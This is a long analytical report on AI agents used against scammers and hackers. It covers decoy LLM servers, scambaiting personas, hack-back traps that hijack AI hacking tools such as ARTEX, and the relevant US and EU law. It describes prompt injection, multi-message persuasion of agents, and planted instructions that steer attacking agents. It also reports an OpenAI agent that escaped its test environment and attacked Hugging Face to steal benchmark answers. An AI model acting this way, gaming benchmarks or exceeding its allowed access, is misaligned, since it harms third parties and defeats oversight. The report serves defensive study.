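*Bring your own agent*, from the security company Zenity Labs, describes three operators who used the company's decoy AI servers to power their own tools between March and May 2026. Two were running autonomous programs that look for ways into computer systems. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a group with five AI agents working together that turned to an exposed server as a backup after using up its paid credits. A defender who put a capable model behind such a decoy would be supplying it free to people who may be attacking someone else.

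On 31 August 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, published a stranger case in which one of its researchers had set up a honeypot that posed as an Ollama server with a few ordinary models. Ullrich (2026) explains in *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* that people then began asking it for models it had never offered. Apparently someone had found the server and advertised it to clients as offering much better models, such as the latest version of Anthropic's Opus. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) adds that the server was listed in directories of free AI services.

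Then the honeypot received a real coding session from a user who had connected a coding agent, a program that reads and changes files on a person's computer under the direction of a model running elsewhere. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a summary of the SANS report, says the honeypot received the session history, output from the user's file system, the folders in use and a list of the tools the agent could run. The honeypot hadn't requested any of this, but coding agents routinely send such material because the model's choice of the next step depends on it.

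The list of tools matters most because a model's reply can direct a coding agent to run one of them, and an agent with permissive settings will do so without asking the user. Whoever controls the server can therefore read the user's work and may be able to run commands on their computer. The SANS honeypot didn't trigger any tools.

Three parties were mistaken about what they were dealing with. The person who advertised the server thought it was real. The user thought they were using a powerful model and probably didn't know who ran it. The researcher had built a decoy for attackers but received a bystander's data. The user may have suspected that the offer was dubious, and Ullrich compares using such a service to playing a pirated game, which often contains malware. But nothing in these accounts suggests that the user had attacked anyone.

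Operators normally treat every visitor to a honeypot as a suspect, but here an outsider had brought in users without the operator's knowledge. If the honeypot had automatically sent back a trap designed to disable AI attackers, the trap would have reached this person's computer.

### False details

An attacker can also feed the defender false information through the agent without changing how the agent behaves. For example, a scammer who recognises the agent can give it an innocent person's bank account details.

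The scammer's own interests provide some protection against false details. While he still expects to be paid, he has to name an account that can receive the money, so the account details he gives are most reliable when the agent's persona is most convincing. The operator can't observe how convincing it is, however, and even a real account can belong to a mule who knows nothing about the fraud.

Neither Siadati and colleagues nor CommBank reported how many of the disclosed details were wrong, so it is hard to tell how often scammers name false accounts. False accounts may be rare, but an operator who measures success by the number of disclosures would count each one as a success.

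Attackers can also target the language models that defenders have begun to use to analyse records of attacks, because these records are full of text that attackers wrote. An instruction that had no effect on the decoy could still influence the model that writes the report. Elzer and colleagues describe HIVE-AI, a 2026 project designed mainly to protect the analysis from such injections. To validate that protection, they imitated five AI services and collected 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days, but they don't report how many of the requests contained an injection.

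An attacker may be able to mislead defenders even through a decoy that doesn't use a language model. Cordeiro and colleagues altered the reports of a conventional decoy in the laboratory.

False information from an attacker would matter more if defenders also automated their response to it. Bridges and colleagues want future decoys to generate intelligence for security teams and then reconfigure themselves in response to it, though they acknowledge that automated analysis is still at the proof-of-concept stage. With such decoys, false information could change the defences before anyone had read it.

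### Slow persuasion

An attacker can ask for something small, refer back to it as settled, and then ask for a little more. Elzer and colleagues cite a classification of attacks on AI agents, by Tamuka and colleagues, that lists spreading a request over several messages as a way to get past input filters. A filter that checks each message separately may not flag any of them. A person who approves replies one at a time could miss the pattern too.

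Chatbots have yielded to this kind of pressure in laboratory tests. In Li and colleagues' tests, some scripted attacks succeeded over several messages even with HoneyTrap running. But those attacks sought harmful text from older models, whereas a scammer would want money or information.

Real engagements can last for weeks, which gives the attacker far more time to manipulate the agent. The risk doesn't necessarily rise in proportion, because most scammers believe they are persuading a real person and have no reason to try anything designed for a machine. The extra time adds risk mainly when attackers have worked out that they are talking to an AI and carry on anyway.

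A successful attack would be hard to find in the logs. A scambaiting persona is supposed to grow more trusting, agree with the scammer and promise to pay, and an agent that the scammer had really manipulated would write much the same things. The two could be told apart only if the agent did something its operator hadn't planned, such as revealing a real person's details or using a tool for the scammer's benefit. The usual measures, such as messages exchanged and accounts disclosed, wouldn't detect such actions.

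### Does it matter if the decoy is empty?

Several designers answer all these worries by saying that the decoy contains nothing to take. Malhotra points out that LLMHoney is about as safe as Cowrie because it gives an intruder no real command line to break out of. Splunk's *Introducing DECEIVE* makes the same argument about a similar decoy, but adds that the surrounding code could have flaws and that the company hasn't tested it extensively for them. In lopes.id's *Burn After Writing*, the decoy's model is given only the role it has to play. Separate software adds fake passwords to the replies afterwards, so the model never handles even those.

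For decoys like these, the answer is mostly right, because the model can only print text. The intruder may learn that the server is a decoy or run up a bill, but the operator can delete the server and start again.

If the agent can look up customer records or send messages to other people, an attacker who controls the model can do the same. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "excessive agency" in its 2026 list of the most critical risks for language models. The term means giving a model more power to act than it needs.

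The risk also depends on whether the decoy holds real data, which the operator doesn't always control. Hossain and colleagues' system takes over a real person's conversation, so it has personal details from the start. The SANS honeypot was only a decoy, and a check at launch would have found no sensitive data, but it later received a stranger's session history and file listings.

Finally, even a decoy that holds no secrets can do harm if people act on its reports. If a scammer gives the agent an innocent person's account details and the bank freezes the account, that person may be unable to pay rent, though the agent followed its instructions. If 1% of Apate's 250,000 pieces of intelligence were false, that would be 2,500 wrong leads. A bank can catch some of them by checking each account against its own records before acting, but checking gives real scammers more time to empty their accounts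 and move to others.

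## When does engagement escalate or hurt someone?

When a bank freezes an innocent person's account, the agent may have worked as its operator intended. Other harms depend on how far the operator chooses to go. The table orders six published responses by how far they go, from an ordinary reply to an attack on the attacker's software.

| Response | Example | Where it takes effect | Who else it could hurt |
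|---|---|---|---|
| Replying | A decoy server answers a command | The defender's system, or an outside messaging service | Someone who texted a wrong number |
| Stalling | A talkative persona keeps a caller on the line | The same, plus the attacker's working day | Scam workers who must meet targets |
| Eliciting details | An email agent obtains an account number | The same | The owner of a falsely named account |
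| Passing details on | The operator reports the account to a bank | The bank's or the police's systems | The same account owner, now without access to money |
| Disrupting an attacking program inside the decoy | False documents send an AI agent in the wrong direction | The defender's system, with effects on what the program does next | An authorised tester who strays in |
| Running code in the attacker's tool | A decoy gets the tool to run the defender's program | A computer that belongs to someone else | Whoever owns that computer or keeps data on it |

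A decoy server stays inside the defender's own systems for the first three responses. A scambaiting agent acts outside them from its first message, which reaches the scammer through someone else's email or chat service, but it does nothing there that an ordinary correspondent couldn't do. Passing details to a bank or the police has larger effects, but they decide how to act on the information. A defender who runs code in the attacker's tool is hacking back, and no outsider decides whether that happens.

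Disruption inside the decoy is harder to classify as escalation or harm. The planted text stays on the defender's machine and has no effect until an attacking program reads it, but the program may then waste its owner's money or attack the wrong target. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) calls this an emerging research direction and says it works because such agents rely heavily on the text they observe. Mantis, an early example from *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), automatically sets up decoys and plants instructions for the attacker's model. Its designers tested it only in isolation.

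An operator who moves down the table is escalating. Attackers can also escalate by retaliating, and the agent can escalate by acting more aggressively than its operator intended. Escalation by operators is by far the best documented of the three because the people who build these traps publish their results.

### Running code in the attacker's tool

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) tested a set of defences against PentestGPT, an AI hacking agent, on 11 machines built for hacking contests. With the defences in place, the agent broke into none of them. However, it never gained a first foothold on four of the machines even without the defences, so the reported 100% success rate overstates their effect. Misleading information was enough to stop the agent, so the result isn't evidence for counter-attacks. The researchers separately got an agent to run untrusted code,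 which they write could give a defender access to the attacker's systems.

a16z Crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, tested that possibility directly in November 2026. Its researcher wanted hacking agents to run a program of the researcher's choosing. They did so in nearly 100% of about 100 trials in an offline laboratory, according to Basis Desk's *a16z Crypto Traps AI Hacking Agents With Malicious Code* (2026). Before one change to the trap, the rate had been below 10%. The agents used models from the Chinese DeepSeek and GLM families. Attackers often choose DeepSeek's cheaper models because they don't refuse requests presented as security tests.

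The most specific work concerns ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). A user names a target, and the tool plans and carries out the attack. Criminals also use it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that one series of break-ins at financial firms in South Korea exposed the details of roughly 67,000 people.

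On 28 November 2026, the San Francisco security company NebuSec published *ArtexPot*, a set of seven decoys for ARTEX described as "Honeypots that hack the hacking agent back". In 36 laboratory runs against the first six decoys, NebuSec got its own code to run in ARTEX 33 times, with the fastest success taking 27 seconds. It built the seventh decoy after seeing those results, and that decoy worked in all eight of its runs. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that NebuSec counted a run as a success only when four separate test tasks had finished, so a momentary connection didn't count.

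In these cases NebuSec took over the tool, but The Hacker News notes that NebuSec didn't show it could reach the machine underneath. The code ran inside a container, a walled-off part of the computer, though the operator's passwords and keys were in the same container. NebuSec also chose the six situations behind the 92% success rate. In the same project, ARTEX carried out none of the eight instructions NebuSec planted for its model, and 17 attempts of a different kind also failed. An agent attacking a real company may never encounter the kind of bait that worked.

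Baldur Security, a Danish company, independently took over ARTEX and published its result on the same day, but it documented only one run with one model. Two teams reached this result with different methods, which makes it more likely that the weakness is real. Neither has measured how often a defender could exploit it against a criminal.

### What would a defender gain?

One argument for such traps is that they can interrupt an attack as it happens, while a defender who waits for someone to read a log may be too late. Some intrusions with ARTEX went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to an FBI alert that David summarises.

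Removing the tool from circulation hasn't ended its use either. ARTEX's developer took it off the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2026. Researchers have since identified 8,427 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, and 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The count is by internet address, so an operator who changed servers could appear more than once.

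A takeover might also reveal who is attacking and whom else they have attacked, since the tested version of ARTEX kept so much information in one place. If any target could be a trap, automatically attacking thousands of them would become riskier. Both benefits are plausible, but nobody in the laboratory tests identified a criminal, warned another victim or discouraged an attack.

Defenders can get much of the benefit without leaving their own systems. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (November 2026) describes 59 runs of ARTEX in a cloud account containing canaries, which are false credentials and files that raise an alarm when touched. Every run set one off, most within five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries and chose where to put them. But an alarm after five minutes would let a defender lock the intruder out long before the three-hour mark, at no risk to anyone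 else's computer. A counter-attack is worth its extra risk only if it achieves something that locking the intruder out doesn't.

### Whose computer is it?

Criminals often don't own the computers they attack from. Alum (2026), in *Artex AI attack consoles*, reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 exposed ARTEX control panels, many of them on rented hosting. A defender who ran code on one of those rented servers would be using a hosting company's equipment, and any damage beyond the tool could harm that company or its other customers.

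An attacking agent may have no criminal behind it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. PentesterLab (2026) explains that the agent was trying to steal the answers to a benchmark and worked from an external environment for running code. Hugging Face had every reason to stop the agent, but a counter-attack could have damaged the servers of the uninvolved company that provided that environment, which would have been much harder to justify. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

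Honest security testers can also attack the wrong company by mistake. A tester may have permission to attack one company whose old web address now leads to another company's server. Joensen (2026), in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, warns that ARTEX is very likely to run into such cases, and in Baldur's tests it quickly turned to companies that merely resembled the target. A code review described by The Hacker News found that ARTEX checks its limits only in its own records and doesn't apply them to the commands its agents run. The other company would see a real attack by a tool that criminals use. If it had set an automatic trap, the tester's machine would run the trap's code, and that machine might hold a client's confidential data.

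Automation makes such mistakes harder to prevent. A trap that works in 27 seconds leaves no time for a person to find out who owns the attacking computer. Waiting for approval would help, but it would give up the speed that is the main argument for the trap. The operator could instead limit what the trap does after it succeeds. NebuSec says it designed its public honeypot to collect basic information and disconnect, which is much safer than leaving a way back in. But if a real attacker's tool visits, the information presumably comes from a computer that NebuSec has no permission to enter. NebuSec describes the project as research only and warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions.

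No published case shows a trap of this kind hurting a bystander, so the risk is an inference from well-documented facts about where attacks come from.

### Will attackers adapt?

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tried to answer this by playing the attacker themselves. They gave PentestGPT several kinds of protection and measured how often the traps still worked, as well as how often the agent wrongly avoided harmless material:

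| The attacker's protection | Traps that still worked | Harmless material avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | Not measured |
| The agent can consult the researchers' own paper | 78.1% | 8.8% |
| A general warning in its instructions | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| Further training of the model | 10.7% | 49.2% |
| A majority vote of several detectors | 14.2% | 25.1% |

With the warning, the agent avoided almost every trap, but it also avoided nearly everything else, so it could hardly attack. The majority vote was the best compromise. Even with the vote, an agent that met ten traps would fall for at least one about 78% of the time, if each encounter is independent. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues conclude that an agent has to trust some of what it reads to function, and that this favours the defender.

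The argument is strong for GPT-4o, the 2024 model behind these figures, but better models may not face such a harsh choice. When Cordeiro and colleagues gave agents clues, the agents caught many conventional decoys and hardly ever mistook a genuine service for one. The two tests used different traps, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do suggest that an agent can be cautious and still useful.

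Attackers could also protect themselves without recognising any traps. David advises anyone who runs such an agent to give each task a disposable, isolated environment, keep passwords out of it and restrict its connections. If criminals follow the same advice, a trap might still succeed, but the defender would find almost nothing in that environment. NebuSec tested one version, ARTEX 0.3.15. The tool now circulates in modified copies and a commercial edition, so some users may already have a safer version.

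If attackers isolated their agents, false documents and alarms would lose less of their effect than counter-attacks would. An isolated agent still has to read what it finds, and it still sets off an alarm when it tries a false password.

### When the attacker hits back

The Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網 reported that Apate's agents had made some scammers angry enough to swear, but there seem to be no published cases of a scammer or intruder taking revenge on the operator of an AI agent. Elzer and colleagues recorded attempts to exhaust decoys, but these don't count as revenge because the visitors probably took the decoys for ordinary AI servers.

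The closest precedent dates from 2006 and involves Blue Security, an Israeli company whose Blue Frog program automatically sent complaints to websites advertised in spam. In May of that year, a spammer retaliated by emailing threats to Blue Frog's users and flooding the company's website with traffic. When the company redirected visitors to its blog, the flood knocked out the blogging services TypePad and LiveJournal, which had nothing to do with the dispute. Blue Security shut Blue Frog down about two weeks after the attack began.

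Blue Frog is an imperfect comparison, because it sent so many complaints that it burdened the spammers' websites. An agent that wastes one scammer's afternoon is much less provocative, and the scammer may never realise what happened. Taking over an attacker's tool is far more provocative. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the tool, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group. A small company that ran code in such a group's tool could provoke an opponent with far more resources. This is also an inference, but the possible loss is large enough to matter even if retaliation is rare.

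The absence of reports of retaliation is only mildly reassuring, because companies have little reason to publicize revenge attacks and victims often can't tell them from ordinary ones. The danger is greater when an agent has taken over a real customer's conversation, because the scammer already knows whom to blame.

### When the agent goes too far

An agent might insult a scammer, threaten to call the police, or name a real person as a supposed relative or lawyer. It might also use its tools more aggressively than its operator expected. There seem to be no published cases of a defending agent doing any of this to a live attacker on its own initiative.

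Laboratory tests have come close to harming innocent users. When Vero and colleagues told their decoys to try prompt injection on attackers, some decoys also tried it on harmless requests. In HoneyTrap, which deceives suspected attackers in a chat service, the agents strengthen the deception as they judge the user more likely to be malicious. An honest user whose questions seemed increasingly suspicious would therefore be deceived more with each message.

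The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about AI agents in general. While working on a benchmark, OpenAI's agent took roughly 17,600 actions against another company's systems because stealing the answers was easier than solving the problems. A defending agent with a goal such as "identify the attacker" and tools that reach the internet could make a similar choice. An agent that can only write text for a person to approve is far less able to do this. Most scambaiting systems in published research resemble this more limited kind, which may be why they have produced no such incident.

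### The people typing the messages

Many people who send scam messages are victims of crime themselves, like the trafficked workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed. People who have escaped from scam compounds have often described being beaten for missing targets. An agent that occupies one of these workers for three weeks and never pays could plausibly get that worker hurt.

There seems to be no published research on whether engaging attackers leads to escalation or hurts someone. The results from CHATTERBOX, the email platform and Apate don't include what happened to the person on the other side, and the operators of these systems have no obvious way to find out. Researchers could ask former workers, as Gressel and colleagues did about other subjects.

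The effect on workers could go either way. If supervisors judge them by the money they bring in, a convincing agent looks like any other target who didn't pay. The agent might even protect a worker for a while if supervisors count promising conversations. The worker could be in the most danger later, when a senior specialist takes over to collect the money and discovers that the victim doesn't exist. The supervisor may then blame the worker for failing to notice.

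The possibility that workers will be punished is not a good argument for ruling out engagement with these scammers, because any defence that works against the scams creates a similar risk. A public warning that persuades someone not to pay also leaves a worker short of a target, and few people would withhold the warning for that reason. If the scam succeeds, the victim loses their savings and the compound earns the money to keep operating.

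Forced labour is a good argument against stalling scammers for its own sake. A captive's hour costs the organisers very little, so wasting it achieves little, and any harm may fall on the worker. Getting the number of an account that a bank can block hurts the organisers more directly, and the agent can stop once it has the number. If the agent's operator knows that a scam relies on forced labour, they have good reason to keep conversations short and productive, and no reason to let the agent taunt anyone.

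### Do attackers move on to other victims?

Little is known about what scammers do after a conversation with an agent ends, because the studies of scambaiting agents didn't follow scammers to their next target. A scammer who loses an afternoon might contact fewer people that week, or might work longer. The shift from phone scams to online contact in Australia has many possible causes, and it is unknown whether, or how much, the agents contributed.

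Hacking agents may abandon a target more readily than people do, because a program has no pride or patience to lose. In Tracebit's earlier tests with a fake security report, some agents gave up without touching targets they could have exploited. This protected the test network, but a criminal with a list of a thousand companies could have sent the same agent to the next one, and a laboratory test with one network can't detect that.

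Moving an attack elsewhere can still help if the next target has better defences or the attacker loses time. But the public benefits less than the defender would estimate from its own figures, and the benefit could be zero. Sharing what the agent learned is the best protection against merely moving attacks elsewhere, because a blocked account or a shared warning also helps people the defender has no contact with. Phone companies could measure how much harm still moves elsewhere by introducing agents in some regions before others, then comparing losses across all channels, including those without agents.

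## What does the law allow, and who is answerable?

A company that answers a scammer or runs a decoy server is mostly acting lawfully, but it has to follow rules on recording, personal data and, in the EU since 2026, disclosing that it uses AI. A company that breaks into the attacker's computer is usually committing a crime, though in 2026 the US government announced a programme of approved counter-attacks.

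### Why talking isn't hacking

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. It also prohibits knowingly sending "a program, information, code, or command" and intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A first offence of intentionally causing damage can bring ten years in prison if the harm is serious, for example a loss of $5,000.

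An ordinary conversation involves neither offence. The scammer contacts the persona, reads its replies on his own device and decides what to reveal. An intruder on a decoy server is using the defender's machine, so the defender doesn't need access to anyone else's.

A defender can still break the law during a chat. Logging in to a scammer's email is probably unauthorised access, even if the scammer accidentally revealed the password. Logging in to a fake investment site with an account the scammer created for the persona is easier to justify, because the scammer invited the persona to use it.

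The CFAA exempts the lawfully authorised work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but it has no exception for victims. It protects a criminal's computer as it does anyone else's, and it covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communication. Anyone who suffers enough damage or loss can sue, including a hosting company whose rented server the attacker was using.

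Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised, even if the attempt fails. Impairing a computer through an unauthorised act is a more serious offence and carries a maximum of ten years in prison in most cases. The Act has no defence for a victim who retaliates.

Text that a defender plants for an attacker's AI agent to read is harder to classify, because the CFAA's damage offence covers sending "information" and doesn't require the sender to enter the other computer. A false document that wastes the agent's time seems unlikely to count as damage. Text meant to make the agent delete its owner's files is much closer to the offence. Traps such as ArtexPot, which run the defender's code in the attacker's tool, also risk breaking the ban on unauthorised access. Courts don't seem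 to have ruled on any of these.

### Who may hack back?

Members of Congress have tried several times to give victims more freedom to respond to attacks. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 but never enacted, would have protected victims from prosecution for entering an attacker's system to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack, as long as they notified the FBI first. It would not have let them destroy other people's data.

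More recent bills would revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to attack enemy vessels. Rudolph describes a bill from August 2025 that would let the president license companies to pursue cybercriminals abroad. Congress had taken no action on it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*. Senator Mike Lee has since proposed a similar licence, his office announced in *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*.

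On 12 August 2026, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed a memorandum that directs the government to authorise selected companies to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, explains the conditions. Officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation. The company must post at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its agreement. It must also stop and report any operation that goes beyond its approved scope, for instance by hitting an American's computer.

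This doesn't help a bank that wants to hack a scammer on its own initiative. Even approved companies face some legal risk. Cooley points out that the CFAA's exemption for government agencies may not fully cover a private company working for one, and that an American contract gives no immunity from another country's hacking laws. The memorandum set a deadline of 11 October 2026 for detailed procedures.

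The programme could also affect defenders who only talk to attackers. Approved companies may buy intelligence from other businesses, so an account or server that a scammer named to an agent could become a target. Cooley advises suppliers to find out beforehand how the government's contractors might use their data and what liability they could incur.

Japan has reserved the power to hack back for the state. Under a law passed on 16 May 2025, the police and the Self-Defense Forces may break into servers used for attacks and disable them, as Communications of the ACM's *Securing Japan from Online Attacks* describes. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Japan’s New Active Cyber Defense Law* adds that they may do so only when necessary to prevent or limit serious incidents, and that the government expected the power to be in operation within a year and a half. Companies' role is mainly to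 share information and report attacks, and the law would not protect a Japanese company that hacked back.

### Recording the conversation

US federal law lets a participant record a call without telling the other person, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a confidential call. Germany makes it a crime to record someone's private speech without permission. These rules have no general exception for calls from scammers. The agent's operator often can't tell where a caller is.

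A company normally solves this by announcing that it records calls, but an AI posing as a grandmother can't plausibly do that. A phone company that diverts calls could play the announcement first, but that might warn the scammer. It is also unclear whether a supplier whose AI handles the call for a phone company counts as a participant or an outside listener.

Written messages are simpler because the recipient gets a copy anyway. Keeping and sharing them mainly raises data protection issues, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects both scammers and bystanders. An operator needs a lawful reason to process their data. Preventing fraud can be one, if the operator needs the data and the person's interests don't outweigh that need. The operator must also keep the data accurate and secure, and delete it when it is no longer necessary. Stricter rules for data about criminal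 offences can make a private database of suspected scammers hard to justify without support in national law.

The GDPR normally requires an organisation that collects data directly from someone to tell them so at the time, with no general exception for undercover work. National laws can restrict this duty to protect criminal investigations, so a private operator has to check whether any such restriction covers its work. When an organisation gets data about someone from another source, it can stay silent if telling that person would seriously undermine its purpose in collecting the data. An operator may therefore find it easier to justify not informing the owner of an account than not informing the scammer who named it.

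### False accounts and entrapment

Most personas break a platform's rules. Facebook, for example, requires people to use the name they go by in everyday life, and WhatsApp restricts automated messaging. A platform usually responds by closing the account, although it could sue for breach of contract. Breaking these rules is probably not a crime in the US. The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, and the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy lists a false dating profile among the examples of what prosecutors shouldn't charge under the Act.

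Platforms have a good reason to ban false accounts, since scammers depend on them too and a platform can't easily tell a defender's persona from a criminal's. Operators could ask platforms for permission. CHATTERBOX used invented people on three platforms, but Spokoyny and colleagues' ethics statement does not discuss the platforms' rules.

Operators also worry about entrapment, a doctrine that mainly limits the state. In the US, defendants can use it as a defence if government agents induced them to commit a crime they weren't already inclined to commit. In England, a judge can stop a prosecution if the police did too much to bring about the crime. A bank acting independently of the state generally can't entrap anyone in this sense, and a scammer can't sue it for entrapment.

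This changes if the police direct the bank's agent, because the bank may then be acting for the state. A scammer who wrote first and asked for money would still have a weak entrapment claim, but he would have a much stronger one if the agent had suggested the fraud. Siadati and colleagues cite advice that scambaiters should avoid entrapment in any case. That advice is sensible because an agent that proposes crimes produces poor evidence and may draw in people who would never have committed one.

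### Must the agent say it is an AI?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that talks directly with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name. A bank that builds its own agent is therefore the provider, but if it buys a finished agent from a security company, that company is normally the provider.

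The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A related duty to mark AI-generated text, sound and images in a way that software can detect took effect the same day, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a system must disclose what it is whenever someone asks. This is a serious problem for an agent that must pass as human to be useful. Scammers often ask personas whether they are real, so an agent that followed this guidance would seldom keep a scammer talking for long.

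Article 50 has an exception for systems "authorised by law" to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, with safeguards for other people's rights. In May, the European Commission's *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026) suggested that the exception could cover "private actors, such as security companies or financial institutions", if a law authorised them. The final July version removed those words and, besides the police, mentions only public authorities. It also explains that the exception requires a law explicitly authorising the undisclosed use of AI.

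A private defender acting alone is therefore probably outside the exception. Many banks have a general duty to prevent fraud, but that doesn't look like explicit permission to deceive people with an AI. A bank working for the police under a law that allows undercover AI would have a much stronger case. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently, but a company that relied on the May draft would be taking a considerable risk.

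Some defenders don't need the exception, because the duty doesn't apply to them:

- A decoy with fixed replies, such as Lenny or the servers in *OllamaDrama*, isn't an AI system under the Act.
- Messages that an AI drafts are outside the duty if people properly review and send them as the main party to the conversation. The email platform that Siadati and colleagues studied might qualify, since a person reviewed every message. The European Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review isn't enough, so an operator who approves drafts without reading them would not qualify.
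- A system built and used only for scientific research is exempt. A European version of CHATTERBOX might qualify, but probably not if a bank also used it to find accounts to block.
- Exchanges between machines are outside the duty if no person is meant to see the output. An operator can't rely on this just because a scammer might be using AI, since an agent must identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person.

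The guidelines do not discuss decoy computers that use a language model. A human intruder types commands and reads the model's replies, which seems close enough to a conversation to raise the same question.

Article 50 can also apply to companies outside Europe if people in the EU receive their system's output. The European Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU shouldn't be enough by itself. An Australian company that ran agents for a French phone network would clearly have to consider the rule. An American bank would have a reasonable defence if a scammer its agent talked to turned out to be in Romania. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to the authorities, including, in principle, a scammer whom an agent deceived.

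### When an intruder attacks from the decoy

An intruder who takes over a decoy server may use it to attack another company. O'Reilly's *Honeypots* treats the operator's liability to that company as an open question under each US state's law. The CFAA is little help to the victim against the operator, because the intruder broke into the victim's computer.

The victim would probably have to argue negligence by showing that the operator owed it reasonable care, failed to take that care and so caused the loss. The operator could respond that the intruder's crime was the real cause. That argument is weaker than it would be for an ordinary hacked company, because the operator set up the machine to attract intruders and should have expected them. A court would probably consider whether the operator had restricted outgoing traffic and how quickly it reacted. Some states also make it hard to recover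 purely financial losses through a negligence claim.

A decoy that only prints a model's text mostly avoids this problem, but Zenity Labs and SANS have described cases where strangers used decoy AI servers to power their own tools. If a defender's model helped one of those strangers attack a third party, the victim could make much the same argument.

### How CHATTERBOX got permission to deceive

Universities normally require researchers to get people's informed consent before studying them. US federal research rules allow an ethics board to waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver. Spokoyny and colleagues asked their board for a waiver and for permission to use deception. The board approved both and judged the risk minimal, given the study's design and controls.

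The researchers promised not to contact anyone first, though the personas' accounts liked and reposted things to attract scammers. The system would only answer messages, so it would never try to revive a conversation the other person had dropped. The team would screen new contacts and remove contact details from the transcripts. It would not engage again with anyone it had screened out or try to identify any particular scammer.

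That last promise matters most to the argument. Spokoyny and colleagues reason that the work shouldn't directly cause tangible injury even to the scammers, because nobody is trying to identify them. A bank's agent collects account details so that someone can act on them, so the board's decision is a poor precedent for that use. Banks also don't usually need a board's approval.

The ethics statement also omits the risk that supervisors will punish forced workers for spending weeks on an invented victim.

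### An innocent person's account number

Suppose a bank's agent is chatting with a scammer who names an account at a second bank. The account belongs to a woman who has no part in the fraud. The first bank reports the number, the second bank freezes the account, and she can't pay her rent. Her legal position depends a good deal on whether this happens in the US or in an EU country such as Ireland.

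| Question | United States | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agent disclose that it is an AI? | There is no general federal duty, though state rules vary | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| May the first bank break into the account to check it? | No | No |
| May it share the number with the second bank? | Yes, with protection from lawsuits if both banks meet the conditions | Usually, if sharing is necessary and proportionate |
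| What does it owe the woman directly? | Probably little, unless state law gives her a claim | Accurate data, correction of errors and possibly compensation |

In the US, section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets banks that have registered with the Treasury share information about suspected money laundering, and protects them from being sued for sharing it. A separate law protects banks that report suspicions to the government. Neither law protects the second bank from every claim about the freeze itself, so the woman's strongest claim is probably against her own bank, under her account agreement and state law.

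In Ireland she has rights against the first bank, even though she has never been its customer, because it processed her personal data. If it broke the GDPR, for example by reporting the scammer's word as established fact, she can claim compensation for financial loss and distress. If software froze the account with no meaningful human involvement, she may also be able to demand that a person review the decision. The first bank could also be responsible for an automated decision. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing an automated score can itself count as the decision if another company relies heavily on it.

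Article 50 would not help her, because the bank would have owed any disclosure to the scammer. If the agent should have identified itself, the bank could face a fine.

She may struggle to use any of these rights because she is unlikely to know the agent exists. In Ireland and the US, rules against tipping off suspected money launderers can stop either bank from telling her about a report. She would know only that her account had stopped working. She would have to start by complaining to her own bank, which may know little more than that another bank had flagged the number.

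## How is the agent kept contained?

Legal remedies come after the harm, so to prevent it an operator has to limit what the agent can do and what an attacker can do through it. People who ran honeypots before language models existed worked out most of the principles for doing this.

### An intruder called Berferd

In January 1991, someone tried to steal the password file from the computer that connected AT&T Bell Laboratories to the internet. Bill Cheswick, who worked there, sent him a fake one. Five days later the intruder came back and sent commands that would have given him an account on the machine. Cheswick recounts in *An Evening with Berferd* that he didn't want to let the man in but wanted to see what he would try next, so he read each command as it arrived and faked a plausible result by hand.

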